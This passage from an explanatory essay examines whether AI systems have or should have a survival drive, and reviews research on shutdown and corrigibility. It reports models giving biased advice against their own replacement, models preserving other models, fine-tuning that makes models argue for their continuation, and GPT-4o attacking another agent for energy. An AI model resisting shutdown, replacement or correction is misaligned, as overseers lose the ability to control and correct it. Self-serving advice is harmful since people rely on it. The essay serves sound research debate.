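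Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models showed this bias more than 40% of the time. Grok 4 Fast, in its non-reasoning mode, showed it in 78% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the new system was only marginally better. More reasoning and describing the successor as a continuation of the model both reduced the bias.

Migliarini and colleagues count a model as biased only if it favours itself both as the old system and as the new one. But the new system isn't running yet, so only the old one has an existence to protect. A lawyer assigned first to one client and then to the other would produce the same pattern without wanting either to survive. The study includes a neutral judge to control for ordinary caution about upgrades, but this doesn't distinguish an advocate from an agent that wants to live. The results do show that many models give biased advice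 about their own replacement, which matters to anyone who relies on that advice.

Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models also acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing about protecting loved ones and strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either explanation could also account for some apparent self-protection, because a model that resists any shutdown would resist its own.

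Researchers can deliberately train this behaviour into models. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), they fine-tuned models on examples that treat continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 conversations of up to eight turns. In one conversation that the judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for its continuation but neither refused shutdown nor deceived anyone. Such models could help to check tests for a wish to survive, which should at least distinguish them from models without this training. Even then, the trained models might have learned to argue for survival without learning to act for it.

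Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates they found may not apply to newer ones. None gives good evidence that a model values survival for its own sake. Google DeepMind's post-task test separates survival from task completion most clearly, and it found no resistance.

### The case for needs that can be satisfied

Even if today's models don't have a survival drive, a designer might want to build one into an agent. One argument for doing so is that needs have limits. An agent that wants to deliver as many parcels as possible can always use more vans, more electricity and more control. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024), Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö favour goals that an agent can satisfy, because such goals limit extreme action. For example, a robot that aims to keep its battery at 60 has no reason to charge it further.

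The set point limits how much charge the robot wants at one time, but it does less to limit how certain the robot wants to be of having that charge later. Suppose the robot is at its set point of 60, its drive is the square of its distance from that point, and there is a 1% chance that someone will lock it away from the charger until its battery is empty. The lockout would raise its drive by 3,600, so preventing it would lower the expected drive by about 36, as much as charging from 54 to 60 would. A robot that is already at its set point could therefore still have a reason to barricade the charger.

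A second argument is that an agent with needs could come to care about the needs of others. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiment, an agent shared reliably only when its partner's drive added to its own. A simple calculation shows why. Low energy gave an agent a drive of about 3.0 and high energy about 0.05, a difference of roughly 2.9. The researchers gave the partner's drive a weight of 0.5, so if a well-fed agent passed its food to a hungry partner, the partner's recovery lowered the shared drive by half of 2.9. The agent also took a 10% risk of becoming hungry on that step, which raised the shared drive by a tenth of 2.9 on average. Over a single step, helping therefore lowers the expected shared drive whenever the partner's drive has a weight above 0.1. At a weight of 0.5, an agent should feed itself first if both are hungry, then its partner.

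Yoshida and Man also tried two larger worlds. In one, the agent had to carry food along a row of five squares to a partner that couldn't move. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an agent whose energy fell below −0.7 was stuck until its partner fed it. Accidents sometimes caused this without warning. A stuck agent used 0.001 units per step and died at −1, so its partner had about 300 steps to bring food. In both worlds, agents learned to help when they shared a drive, but not when they could only observe each other's energy.

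In a final experiment, the agent couldn't see its partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, as a facial expression depends on a feeling. The agent learned to work out its energy from its own display, then applied the same rule to its partner's display. In the world with the row of squares, runs lasted about 2,100 steps on average when the agent shared the drive it inferred, and about 2,600 to 2,800 when it could also use the partner's state to choose its actions. Runs lasted about 340 to 360 steps when the agent only observed its partner.

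This worked because both agents produced their displays in exactly the same way. People don't express hunger or fear as a robot would, so a robot that assumed they did could misread them. Sharing a drive also doesn't make an agent accept shutdown. If its partner depended on it for food, the agent would have another reason to stay on.

Masumori and Ikegami offer a third argument. If AI agents need resources and support from society, they may find it worthwhile to cooperate, and this reason to cooperate could adapt as society changes. But a survival drive favours cooperation only while cooperation is the best way to get what the agent needs. In their experiment, GPT-4o usually attacked when the only energy available was another agent's.

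### The case against

An agent with an intrinsic survival drive counts every shutdown as a loss, even when people order it for a good reason and the agent agrees with them about the task. The survival robot would still expect to lose 91 points even if it accepted that its work was finished and that a replacement would do the next job better.

Bengio and colleagues worry most about such a drive in a highly capable agent. They argue that an agent with superhuman skills in persuasion and programming could be a serious danger even if its instinct for self-preservation were no stronger than an ordinary person's. They also warn that some people may deliberately deploy self-preserving AI because they underestimate the risk, expect to profit or want machines to replace humanity. Since nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, they recommend caution and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and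 predicts events without pursuing goals in the world.

A supporter of a built-in drive could reply that leaving it out doesn't prevent self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues expect agents to protect themselves as a means to whatever goal people give them. A drive that designers specified, with a known set point, might be easier to measure and adjust than one that emerged unnoticed.

However, a built-in drive adds to the instrumental reason rather than replacing it. If the delivery robot also got a point for each step alive, it would lose about 101 points instead of 10 if it were shut down before the delivery. Finishing the task, or learning that a replacement could do it, would no longer remove most of the loss, and those are the situations in which people most often want to switch a machine off.

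The case against an intrinsic drive also has a difficulty, because people want agents that act, and an agent that doesn't look after itself is less useful. Bengio and colleagues accept that others may build agents anyway, and suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. A robot has to recharge and avoid stairs, but an instrumental reason is often enough for this everyday care, since it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery. The case for an intrinsic drive is therefore strongest for an agent that has to look after itself between tasks, or that can't predict how neglecting itself will affect its work.

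### Caring about breakdown but not shutdown

A designer might want a robot that avoids breaking down but is indifferent to being switched off. Under drive reduction, a robot at its set point receives no penalty for a painless shutdown, but it receives none for a sudden fatal accident either. The designer can correct this by treating a dead robot as one with an empty battery, but shutdown then carries the same penalty as death unless she makes an exception.

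Suppose the designer gives the robot zero points from the moment a person switches it off. A robot that loses points on every step when its battery is low may then score higher switched off than on, and so try to get someone to press the switch. Thorstad discusses a theorem about this problem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, it will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when it stays on, and try to cause the press if it prefers what happens when it is switched off. To make the robot leave the switch alone, the designer would have to keep the two outcomes exactly equal in value as the robot's circumstances changed.

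One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the switch, not about the interference itself. Thorstad thinks an agent that respected people's wishes would prefer not to interfere, at least once someone had asked it to stop. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A designer who could instil this preference wouldn't need to balance the rewards, but she would have to be confident that it was stronger than the drive to stay alive.

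Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind in 2026. The agents collected coins in grid worlds where pressing a button changed how long the game lasted. They learned to choose each length about equally often while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

Thorstad objects that an agent indifferent to how long it runs performs worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent learns to choose the long game and collects 100, while an agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5. Indifference could also affect a robot's upkeep, because a robot with no preference between stopping today and stopping next year has no reason to recharge just to last longer.
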